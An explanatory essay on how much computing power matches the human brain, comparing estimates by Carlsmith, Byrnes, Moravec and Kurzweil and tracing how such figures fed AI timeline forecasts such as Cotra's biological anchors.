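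Developers can also reduce the computing power needed to run a model by using more in training. They can train a small model for longer, or train a large model and then use it to teach a small one (distillation). In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, suggests why distillation works. While it is learning, a large model may need room to keep track of a huge number of hypotheses, nearly all of them false. After training, most of these are useless, and the rest fit into a much smaller model. If so, the computing power needed to learn a skill is a poor guide to how much is needed to use it.

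### How low the minimum could be

Byrnes thinks the minimum is well below 1e15 FLOP/s. In 2023 he put a 75% probability on the claim that a single gaming computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card could run, at human speed, an AI system that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. That card performs about 8.3e13 FLOP/s. He stood by the estimate in 2024. The median estimate of 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was higher, at 3e17 FLOP/s for an AI system that matches humans, measured five years after the first one appears.

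His argument starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes through synapses, with the lower values for most of the inputs:

1e13 to 1e14 spikes through synapses per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s

Byrnes then argues that the total could fall by perhaps a factor of 100, to between 1e11 and 1e12 FLOP/s, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for a computer instead of simulating neurons. Some of what the brain does, such as processing smells, is also irrelevant to science. He believes the whole cerebellum is mostly a way of coping with slow signals between neurons, which a computer wouldn't need. He describes 1e14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit.

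The factor of 100 matters most. Byrnes says he gives no justification for it, but he offers an analogy similar to the earlier one about simulating a chip's transistors. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer who wanted to reproduce its behaviour perfectly on a PC struggled to do so in real time even at 3,000 megahertz. In the 1990s, less exact programs had already run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs. Perfect accuracy therefore required a clock about 120 times as fast, for a difference most players would hardly have noticed.

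The developers of the less exact programs could see whether a game still worked. Nobody can yet do the same for most of the brain, so we don't know which details a program could drop or how much computing power that would save. Without the factor of 100, Byrnes's estimate is the bottom part of Carlsmith's range.

Byrnes's 75% is also a probability about what people will build within about three years of learning how to make such a system, while the minimum depends only on whether a suitable program could exist. His biggest doubt is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate by using much more computing power. Real systems would then need far more than one graphics card, but the minimum could still be as low as he thinks. Someone who accepts the rest of his argument should therefore be more than 75% confident that 8.3e13 FLOP/s is enough in principle,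 at least for scientific work.

Chess is another reason to suspect that some hard tasks need very little computing power. In 2018 Paul Christiano pointed out that people once thought chess drew on all of human intelligence, yet a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can play it far better than any human. Byrnes roughly compares the sizes to support this. A superhuman chess network probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano concluded that a system designed for science might be better at it than people are, even if the system were no smarter than a crow.

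The comparison with the bee is less clear in FLOP/s. A chess network of this kind uses most of its parameters once for each of the 64 squares, so evaluating one position takes up to about 6e9 FLOP (2 × 50 million × 64), and a program may evaluate many positions before each move. Carlsmith's method gives 1e9 to 1e11 FLOP/s for the bee's synapses at one spike per second. Playing chess may therefore take about as much computing power as a bee's brain. That is still a tiny fraction of the estimate for a human brain, but chess, unlike science, has fixed rules and a clear winner.

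Much of the disagreement with Byrnes is about memory. He originally estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse, partly because 10 gigabytes is enough to store 100 bits every second for 25 years, which already seemed too much to him. The RTX 4090 could read all of it 100 times per second. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That much would no longer fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, though Byrnes doesn't think this changes his conclusion much.

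Jacob Cannell, who has written about the computing power of brains, objected that a compressed memory takes more computation to use. If the brain spreads a little information over a huge number of synapses, it may do so to save computation, and a program that packs the same information into 10 gigabytes could need many more FLOP/s. Byrnes replied by comparing the brain to GPT-3. He assumed that a tenth of the cortex does roughly what GPT-3 does, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. At 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, that tenth would use 3e12 FLOP per thought, while he allowed 3e11 for GPT-3 to process and learn from one token. GPT-3 therefore seems to need only a tenth as much arithmetic, even though it stores its information much more compactly.

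This reply is fairly weak. By the rule of thumb, GPT-3 needs 3.5e11 FLOP to process a token, and two or three times that if it also learns from it, so the advantage shrinks to a factor of three or four. A commenter who assumed 1e13 FLOP/s for the brain found that GPT-3 used nearly three times as much computation as the brain, about 8e11 FLOP versus 3e11. There is also no good reason to equate one token with one thought. Another commenter thought Byrnes had assumed the answer by supposing that a language model from 2022 already stores everything human-level language requires.

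Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has suggested that far less computing power than Byrnes estimates could be enough. He thinks a superintelligence could probably write a program that matches human intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with less fine control of movement. He also wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could eventually do it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes found no written justification for either claim, and both conflict with Christiano's suggestion that on at least one task the brain comes within a factor of 10 or 100 of the best possible method. If the brain's own methods take 1e15 FLOP/s and that task uses half of the brain's resources, the minimum would be at least 5e12 FLOP/s, far more than any home computer of 1995 could perform.

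Byrnes quotes an objection to the 286 that is one of the few attempts to argue for an actual lower limit. The objection is that a program processing live video has to do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, which alone would be too much for the chip. We can estimate the load from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Ten images per second, with one operation per fibre, would take 1e7 operations per second, but a 286 executes only one or two million instructions per second.

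Even this isn't a proof, because a program might examine only the few pixels that seem important. To rule that out, we would need a task that people can do and in which any single pixel could change the right answer, but people often miss much larger changes in what they see. If someone did find such a task and prove the limit, it would still be only 1e7 FLOP/s, a hundred million times lower than 1e15.

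## Why no single figure is equivalent to the brain

You could estimate how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that carries the same traffic as a steel one. But Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, suggests that we can't say how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to until we know what the number is for. Matching its strength, its weight or its cost would each take a different number of bricks.

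Figures for the computing power "equivalent" to a brain depend on what the word means, and a single author may use more than one meaning. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports two figures from Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book, each for a different kind of equivalence. Kurzweil estimated that emulating the brain's neurons would take about 1e19 calculations per second, based on 1e16 synaptic events per second and 1,000 calculations for each. But he thought 1e16 calculations per second would be enough for "functional equivalence", since modeling what a brain region does takes far less computation than modeling all its parts.

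In the appendix to his main report, Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings into four groups. This table gives an example of each:

| What the figure refers to | Example | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Performing the brain's tasks by any method | Moravec's estimate from the retina | 1e14 |
| Performing them in a brain-like way | Carlsmith's median for a neuron-by-neuron model | about 1e15 |
| Performing them with a system that people could find | Metaculus forecasters' median for AI systems five years after the first one that matches humans | 3e17 |
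| Operations that the brain itself performs | Ma and Guo's maximum | 6e18 |

Better evidence would change these figures, but it wouldn't necessarily make them agree, because they answer different questions.

Carlsmith also uses a test that Paul Christiano suggested. A definition of the brain's computing power should give the right answer when applied to a machine whose speed we already know. For a V100, it should give 1e14 FLOP/s.

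### Performing the tasks by any method

The simplest meaning of "equivalent to the brain" is the minimum budget, which is a single number once we fix the amount of memory. Carlsmith finds some support for reading Moravec's estimate this way, because Moravec asked how powerful machines must be to approximate the human intellect.

The minimum computing power needed to match the brain's task performance depends on the tasks and the best possible programs for them, not on how much computing the brain does. Suppose a V100 chip performs 1e14 FLOP/s while running a weather program that does a hundred times as much arithmetic as necessary. The best possible program could produce the same forecasts with 1e12 FLOP/s, so judging the chip only by its forecasts would underestimate its computing power by a factor of a hundred. If the brain's methods are also wasteful, the minimum is below the capacity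 of its hardware, but nobody knows by how much.

The minimum computing power needed is also a poor guide to when AI systems will match people. A superintelligent alien could match the brain's task performance with that much, but human programmers might need far more.

### Performing them the way the brain does

We could rule out the alien's programs by requiring the computer to do the tasks in a brain-like way. Evidence about neurons and synapses would then be more directly relevant. But it is hard to decide how brain-like the computer has to be.

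Take one brain with 1e11 neurons and describe each neuron at three levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists how much arithmetic various neuron models need for each millisecond of activity:

| Model of each neuron | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold (integrate-and-fire) | 5 | 5e14 |
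| Also tracks the membrane's channels (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1,200 | 1.2e17 |
| Tracks the channels separately in 1,000 to 10,000 parts of the cell | 1.2 to 12 million | 1.2e20 to 1.2e21 |

The highest figure is more than two million times the lowest, and none includes the arithmetic at the synapses. If all three models could write software, review papers and ride bicycles equally well, each would be a working model of the brain, and no further measurement of the brain could show which figure is its real computing power.

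More arithmetic doesn't always make a model more like a neuron, either. In the same list, Izhikevich's model reproduces 21 features of how real neurons behave, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model reproduces 19 with about 90 times as much arithmetic. But the Hodgkin-Huxley model's variables represent real channels in the membrane, while Izhikevich's don't represent anything so specific. Izhikevich's model is therefore the better choice if being brain-like means firing like a neuron, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model is better if it means working like one inside.

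Experts don't agree on how detailed a brain simulation needs to be. According to AI Impacts (2015), the participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered three levels of detail most plausible: spikes (1e18 FLOP/s), more detailed electrical activity (1e22 FLOP/s) and chemical concentrations (1e25 FLOP/s). It also reports that Sandberg and Bostrom thought supercomputers might reach these speeds by 2019, 2033 and 2044, respectively. The choice of level changes the forecast by up to 25 years, even with the same assumptions about hardware.

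### Looking for the right level

Perhaps the right level is the brain's algorithm, the steps by which it turns inputs into outputs. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished these steps from the task they accomplish and from the physical parts that carry them out. A program could follow the same steps on different hardware.

But a system can have several algorithms at once. Carlsmith's example is the 6502 processor running the video game *Donkey Kong*. We can correctly describe the chip as transistors that switch on and off, as logic gates made of transistors, as circuits that add numbers using those gates, or as a processor that fetches and carries out instructions. A program could copy the chip at any of these levels and do everything below that level in its own way, so the amount of arithmetic required would depend on the level it copied.

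*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a more exact account of when a physical system performs a particular computation. Roughly, the parts of the computation must correspond to parts of the system, and changing one of those parts must have the effects that the computation predicts. This standard could rule out many wrong descriptions of the brain, but it might leave more than one, since several of the descriptions of the 6502 should pass.

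Choosing the lowest level at which the brain has an algorithm doesn't settle the figure, because it isn't clear whether ion channels are part of that level or below it, and many people who build brain models don't need to know. This choice also gives far too high a figure in the V100 test if the chip's lowest level is its transistors. The earlier allowance of one FLOP per transistor per tick then gives 2e19 FLOP/s instead of 1e14.

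The highest level has the opposite problem. A very general description of the brain might specify only how its two hemispheres divide their work. A program could keep that division and do everything within each hemisphere as efficiently as possible. We would then be asking about the best possible programs again.

Nick Beckstead, who advised Carlsmith on the report, proposed a rule that would exclude such a program. Every state of the program's algorithm must correspond to a state of the brain, and the algorithm must move from state to state as the brain does. Carlsmith thinks something like this might work, but someone would still have to decide how accurate the correspondence must be and which of the program's operations are basic. When a chip multiplies two numbers, for example, it goes through many smaller steps that needn't correspond to anything in the brain. If those steps counted as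 part of the algorithm, hardly any program would satisfy the rule.

People who build brain models can state the level of detail they are aiming for. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that matches the brain's internal causes at "a chosen level of biophysical detail". This definition is sensible for engineers, but it gives a different FLOP/s figure for each level.

### Performing them with a system that people could find

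Forecasters usually care less about whether an AI system resembles a brain than about whether anyone can create it. They could therefore count only systems that some process would find. Carlsmith lists several such processes:

- the work that people will in fact do, which leads to the first human-built system that can perform the tasks
- work that people could do with a particular amount of money, data or computing power
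- a particular training method, such as those used in machine learning today
- a search similar to the evolution that produced the brain
- the work of an imaginary engineer who is as good at engineering as evolution.

Carlsmith prefers the figure for the first human-built system, because it is the most relevant to when AI will match people. Existing AI systems, such as image classifiers, are better evidence for this figure than synapse counts and other facts about neurons, because they show what people can already build.

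The figure depends heavily on who is searching for efficient systems and how long they have. The Metaculus forecasters allowed five years of improvement after the first system, while Steven Byrnes's estimate of 8.3e13 FLOP/s for scientific work allows about three years after people learn how to build such a system. Suppose the first system to perform all the tasks needs 1e18 FLOP/s, and ten years later its developers have reduced this to 1e15. Human brains won't have changed in those ten years, so these numbers mostly measure the state of AI research.

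A search modelled on evolution would avoid this dependence on a particular date. But we would have to specify how many generations it runs for, what environment its creatures live in, and what changes it can make. If evolution ran again, it might not produce the same brain. Carlsmith adds that neuroscientists don't normally think in these terms, so it is hard to ask them for an estimate.

### Operations that the brain performs

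We might hope to avoid all these choices by measuring the brain directly. Perhaps it performs a certain number of operations per second, as a V100 does.

The V100's designers, however, decided what counts as an operation, which nobody did for the brain. Carlsmith points out that the brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it sends spikes through synapses, and either event could count as an operation. Published estimates therefore depend on what they count. In 1958 the mathematician John von Neumann treated each neuron as the basic unit and arrived at 1e11 bits per second. Counts of spikes through synapses give about 1e13 to 1e15 per second. In 2002 the philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins and arrived at 1e21 calculations per second.

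We can't tell from these counts alone how much computing power would be enough to match the brain. We also need to know how many FLOPs can replace one of the operations, and whether a model made of these replacements could still perform the tasks. Finding this out requires the mechanistic method, which raises the same questions about how much detail to include.

Asking how many FLOPs the brain performs doesn't help much either. We could take the question literally and count the places where the brain's physics adds or multiplies two quantities. A synapse that raises a neuron's voltage might count as an addition. But other processes don't correspond to a single arithmetic operation, and a computer might need many FLOPs to reproduce their effect. Leaving these processes out may make the count too low to show what computer we need, but including them means we are again estimating how much computation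 a model needs.

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* describes giving nervous systems a speed in FLOP/s as "at least not trivial, or at worst a mismeasurement". That criticism applies to Ma and Guo, who compare their maximum of 6.24e18 FLOP/s to 78,000 recent graphics processors, which implies about 8e13 FLOP/s per processor. At Carlsmith's median of 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain would match only about a dozen of them. The criticism applies less to estimates of how much computing power would be enough, because these describe the computer that would replace the brain.

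Carlsmith considers one more definition promising. It defines a machine's computing power as the minimum number of FLOP/s needed for the most demanding useful task that a programmer with unlimited skill could make the hardware do. This definition passes the V100 test because the programmer can replace the badly written weather program with one that uses all of the chip's 1e14 FLOP/s productively.

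The definition is harder to apply to a brain, because it isn't clear what counts as programming one. If the programmer could only talk to people and give them things to read, the result would depend on how well brains learn. If the programmer could adjust every synapse directly, a brain might do much more. But with enough freedom to change its cells, the programmer could rebuild it into a different machine. Carlsmith thinks there may be a reasonably precise rule that would prevent this, though he hasn't tried to write one. The tasks would probably also be much harder than anything a typical person can do, so the figure could be higher than the minimum needed for ordinary human tasks.

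### Carlsmith's figure for one type of model

Carlsmith doesn't think any of these meanings is clearly the right one, but he gives probabilities for the minimum FLOP/s needed to run the neuron-by-neuron model mentioned earlier, assuming that the computer can skip multiplications by zero. The model's units and connections play roughly the same roles as the brain's neurons and synapses. The units can be complicated inside, and the model can include other things, but the main computation can't happen in some very efficient program elsewhere.

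| FLOP/s needed | Probability | What might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | about 15% | Neurons fire less than once every ten seconds on average, or one FLOP can cover several spikes |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | about 30% | Simple models of neurons and synapses are enough, and learning adds little |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | about 30% | Learning, dendrites or firing decisions need up to 100 times as much |
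| 1e17 to 1e21 | about 20% | Important changes at synapses need updating at every time step, or neurons are as complicated as large artificial networks |
| Above 1e21 | about 5% | The brain's chemistry is very hard to reproduce with FLOPs, or the arguments for lower figures are wrong in some other way |

The first two rows add up to 45%, so the median is in the third. If that row's 30% is spread evenly over its two orders of magnitude, the median is about 2e15. Carlsmith, who rounds heavily, puts it at around 1e15.

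He thinks 1e15 might be slightly too low for this type of model because integrate-and-fire neurons, updated every millisecond, already use about half of that, which leaves little for dendrites. He also guesses that a synapse needs at least a few FLOP per spike to cover short-term changes in its strength. The total would then stay below 1e15 only if fewer than about 3e14 spikes pass through synapses each second, but his range for that rate goes up to 1e15.

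The median also shows little of his uncertainty. If we spread the probability evenly within each range, there is a 25% chance that the figure is below about 5e13 and a 25% chance that it is above 1e17. Quoting only 1e15 leaves out this 2,000-fold spread.

Carlsmith says that this is not an estimate of the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain. He requires a unit for every neuron because that fits the evidence he knows best, but he admits that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. He could have required one for every ion channel or every thousand neurons. The phrase "roughly the same roles" is also vague, and he says readers who think the question has no clear answer can ignore the probabilities. He finds it very plausible that the tasks don't require a model of every neuron and synapse.

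### The brain as a unit of measurement

A writer can still choose a figure and use it as a unit, as with horsepower. One horsepower is defined as about 746 watts, even though horses vary in power, and nobody expects a 100-horsepower car to do everything 100 horses can. The unit causes no confusion because everyone knows it is a convention.

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses the brain in this way. In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by whether they command the power of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Sharma estimates how much computing each of them could do:

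brain-equivalents = total power × share used for computing × FLOP per joule ÷ FLOP/s per brain

Sharma uses 1e16 FLOP/s for the last term and calls it a rough yardstick, not a claim that this much computing power would reproduce a human mind. This is near the middle of the published range, which Sharma gives as 1e15 to 1e17 in one place and 1e15 to 1e18 in another.

Measuring computing power in brain equivalents makes very large numbers easier to grasp, and it doesn't distort ratios. Humanity now uses about 2e13 watts, while Kardashev's planetary civilisation would have 1e16. With the same chips and the same share of power for computing, that civilisation could do 500 times as much computing as we do. The ratio is the same whether a brain is counted as 1e15 or 1e18 FLOP/s, because the unit cancels out.

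The choice of figure matters when a conclusion depends on reaching a particular number of brains. In one of Sharma's scenarios for 2035, chips perform 1e13 FLOP per joule. At 1e16 FLOP/s per brain, providing one brain-equivalent for each of ten billion people would then take 1e13 watts, or half of the power humanity uses now. It would take only 5% of that power at 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, and five times as much as humanity uses now at 1e17. All three values are within Sharma's range, so the calculation can't show whether reaching this goal would take more power than humanity uses now.

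Writers can also slip back into taking a brain-equivalent literally. Sharma calls one per person "roughly one digital mind per inhabitant", but a yardstick for computing power can't establish that the hardware amounts to a mind. Sharma also calculates that the brain is between 1.5 and 3.5 orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than current AI hardware, and concludes that 20 watts of cortex outperform hundreds or thousands of watts of hardware at the same kind of pattern recognition. The calculation divides 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s by 20 watts, so it applies to a real task only if the task needs that many FLOP/s. Some tasks need far fewer. EfficientNet-B2 uses 1e10 FLOP/s to classify ten photographs per second, which takes a hundredth of a watt at Sharma's own figure of 1e12 FLOP per joule. Ma and Guo conclude that the brain is seven to eight orders of magnitude more efficient than silicon chips,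 and much of their disagreement with Sharma comes from starting with a higher figure for the brain.

A similar problem arises in counting digital minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* uses Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s as a benchmark for how many might exist. By that measure, computers totaling 1e21 FLOP/s could run a million human-like minds, while Sharma's unit would give 100,000. Neither count is evidence that the programs would have minds.

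The unit is also a poor way to work out how many AI systems a group of computers can run. For that, we should divide the computers' total FLOP/s by the FLOP/s that the program uses, which its developers can calculate. A language model the size of DeepSeek-V3 uses about 4e12 FLOP/s when it writes 50 tokens per second. The same computers would have enough arithmetic capacity for about 270 million copies, whatever figure we choose for the brain.

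## How AI forecasts have used brain figures

Forecasters usually treat a brain figure as a threshold. They estimate how many FLOP/s the brain's work takes, then work out when people will be able to afford that much computing. But people may be able to afford the computing before anyone has the right software, so forecasters need to estimate the FLOP/s of a system that people will manage to build.

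### Waiting for a cheap enough computer

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used his estimate of 1e14 instructions per second, scaled up from the retina, as part of a forecast. He argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get access to faster computers. If so, good software should follow soon after good hardware.

The biggest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and could perform a few trillion instructions per second. Moravec expected their successors to pass 1e14 instructions per second within ten years. But he thought nobody would use such an expensive machine for work any person can do, so humanlike robots would have to wait until a computer that powerful cost about $1,000. Computer performance was then doubling about every year, and he expected computers to reach that price in the 2020s.

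Moravec supported his brain figure of 1e14 instructions per second with a comparison from chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose machine running at 3e12 instructions per second, or 1/30 of the brain figure. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction, and later programs played as well on much slower hardware.

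Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how they changed:

| Period | Operations per second | Basis | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1e12 | Switching operations in the brain | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Mid-1980s | 1e13 | Retina, scaled by neurons | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
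| 1990s | 1e14 | Retina, scaled by volume | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose a hundredfold, while the price he assumed for the machine fell by a factor of more than a million. His forecast date changed mainly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings.

Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure and an earlier date. According to Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he expected 1e16 calculations per second, his functional estimate for the brain, to cost $1,000 by around 2020. In the interview *Kurzweil, Ray*, he gave a range of 1e14 to 1e16 and expected a supercomputer to reach that level by 2010. He treated software as a separate problem that researchers would solve by working out how the brain works. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports his prediction that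 by 2029 a machine would pass a Turing test by conversing as convincingly as a person.

Kurzweil also predicted a "Singularity", a period of extremely rapid technological change, in 2045. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, he put the computing power of all living human brains at about 1e26 calculations per second, or 1e16 for each of ten billion people. He expected $1,000 to buy 1e17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 1e26 by the mid-2040s, a billionfold increase in roughly 13 years. At that rate, a hundredfold error in the brain figure would move the date by only about three years, so the date depends much more on the assumed growth rate.

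### When the hardware arrived

Moravec's hardware prediction was good. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, came out in 2022 for about $1,600 and performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's prediction was too optimistic, because at Carlsmith's 2020 price for the V100, $1,000 bought about 1e13 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what Kurzweil had expected.

Single chips reached 1e15 FLOP/s in 2022 with Nvidia's H100, which cost roughly $30,000 and ran at that speed in 16-bit precision. No AI system matched people at every task that year, and none does now. We therefore can't date human-level AI by the first chip to reach 1e15 FLOP/s, although this isn't evidence that the figure is too low in principle.

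Still, Moravec's view that AI would improve along with hardware has held up fairly well. AI systems became able to write software and prove theorems in the decade he named, though robots lag behind. But he based his date on the computing power of a cheap machine, which leaves out the computation needed to create the software. Training GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP, which would occupy one H100 for about ten years even at full speed. Moravec did foresee that large computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times a robot's computing power, would do the learning and then copy the results into cheap robots.

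### From a running cost to a training cost

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did (*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, 2020). Carlsmith chose to study FLOP/s mainly because Cotra's method needed FLOP/s estimates.

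Cotra's main calculation starts with the computation needed to run the model. She took 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten because she judged that the AI designs of 2020 were probably less efficient than the brain. This gives 1e16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second.

Next comes the size of the model. Neural networks usually perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and Cotra expected that 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would be enough to keep up with human speech and reactions. That makes 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30:

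1e16 ÷ 30 ≈ 3e14 parameters

The last step is training:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon × number of data points

The effective horizon is how much experience it takes, in subjective seconds, to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For handling customer service calls, it is at most the length of a call. For learning new skills the way people do, it might be months or years. Larger models need more data, and Cotra assumed that the number of data points rises with the number of parameters raised to a power of about 0.8. At this size, that comes to very roughly one data point per parameter. With a horizon of 30 seconds, the total is:

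1e16 × 30 × 3e14 ≈ 1e32 FLOP

With a horizon of one year, it is about 1e38. Cotra considered the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

This calculation needs a figure for a system that researchers could find. If the smallest possible program for the job runs on 1e12 FLOP/s, but no training method of the 2020s would ever produce it, a forecast based on 1e12 would give far too early a date. If the true minimum is instead 1e13 FLOP/s, a claim that 1e17 is enough is still correct, but a forecast that assumes researchers need 1e17 will probably be too late.

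The brain figure enters the calculation twice, because a model that runs on more FLOP/s has more parameters and so needs more data. Raising the figure tenfold multiplies the training compute by 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63. Raising it from 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s multiplies the training compute by about 4,000.

Cotra described the brain as performing 1e15 FLOP/s, whereas Carlsmith claimed only that 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough to do the same tasks. Her tenfold increase partly corrects for this difference because it allows for what researchers can find. But the factor of ten is a judgement about the AI designs of 2020, and no measurement of the brain could confirm it.

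### A lifetime of learning and a billion years of evolution

A simpler approach is to count the computation a brain does while it grows up. A billion seconds is about 32 years:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

This estimate is only about ten times the training compute of AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the computer game *StarCraft II*. The estimate would be 1e22 FLOP if the brain performs 1e13 FLOP/s, or 1e26 FLOP if it performs 1e17 FLOP/s.

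Cotra doubted that anyone could train a transformative model with so little computing. GPT-3 learned from about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar from 10,000 lifetimes of play. Evolution may also have given babies some knowledge at birth, such as what faces look like. She therefore raised the median about a thousandfold. She then ruled out amounts that companies had already tried and gave less weight to slightly larger ones, because companies would have paid for that much computing if it produced such a valuable model.

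Later training runs support Cotra's doubts. Epoch AI notes in a summary of her method that Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5e24 FLOP to train. That is two and a half times the 1e24 FLOP this calculation gives for a human lifetime, yet PaLM could not do everything a 32-year-old can. A better learning method might still make 1e24 FLOP enough, but researchers had not found one.

At the other extreme, researchers might have to repeat the whole search that produced the brain. Cotra estimated that evolution has had about 1e16 seconds since the first neurons appeared. For a typical moment in that history, she assumed 1e21 animals with about as much computing power as a small worm, or 1e4 FLOP/s each:

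1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

The human brain figure barely affects this estimate. Even today's roughly seven billion humans, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, would together perform slightly less computation than the worms.

Cotra combined six such "anchors". Her genome anchor assumes a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but trained on long examples. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's summary and the weights from Cotra's text.

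| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 1e32 | 20% |
| Genome | 1e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of weeks to years | 1e37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

To get a date, Cotra estimated when a developer could afford each amount of computation. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. According to Epoch AI, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052.

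### Does the brain tell us what AI needs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected using brain figures to forecast AI in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which he wrote largely as imaginary conversations with forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988. His main objection is that the brain's use of a resource doesn't determine how much of it an AI system will use, because the two work differently. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but that was no reason to expect human-level AI as soon as computers could draw 20 watts.

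Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find completely new and better ones before then, so Cotra's date was too late even if her calculations were right.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy at the time, responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism applied to assumptions Cotra hadn't made, such as that transformative AI would come from training one giant model with 2020 methods. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive. If developers could succeed by brute force once they can afford 1e35 FLOP, a cleverer method would only let them succeed sooner.

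Yudkowsky is right that the brain doesn't determine how much computing power is required. The neural network anchors show this, since their medians range from 1e32 to 1e37 FLOP with the same brain figure. Karnofsky's defence works for a late limit, provided that training on this scale would succeed at all. It works less well for the 50% date of 2052, because a late limit should fall after the date with even odds.

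### What made the date too late

The blogger Scott Alexander reviews Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He considers its date no longer plausible but finds that the brain figure had little to do with the error. Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well. Her main mistake was expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year. In Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, they became three times as efficient each year. She had relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, and had said she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

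Effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, therefore grew 10.7-fold per year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. The middle neural network anchor, 3e34 FLOP, is 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 3e23. By a rough calculation, closing that gap would take about 20 years at 3.6-fold growth per year, until 2040. (Cotra's date was later partly because she expected growth to slow down.) At 10.7-fold, it would take less than 11 years, until about 2031. Raising the brain figure from 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s would add only three and a half years at the faster rate.

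Other calculations give similar dates. In 2023 Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model to let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox put Epoch AI's newer data into Davidson's version and got 2030. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also reports that using only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimate.

Yudkowsky argued for an earlier date than Cotra's because either existing methods would work sooner than she thought or researchers would replace them. Alexander thinks the new methods Yudkowsky expected have not appeared, but that the argument still seems right.

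### Could AI do a person's work for $25 an hour?

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiply the probabilities of ten events that they think must all happen by 2043. One of these events is that AI able to do nearly all human work costs less than $25 an hour to run for each person it replaces. They give this a 16% chance, largely because they think the brain performs 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s.

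This figure is near the top of the 1e15 to 1e21 range that they mistakenly attribute to Carlsmith. He thinks 1e21 is very probably enough, so a figure close to it is a poor central estimate.

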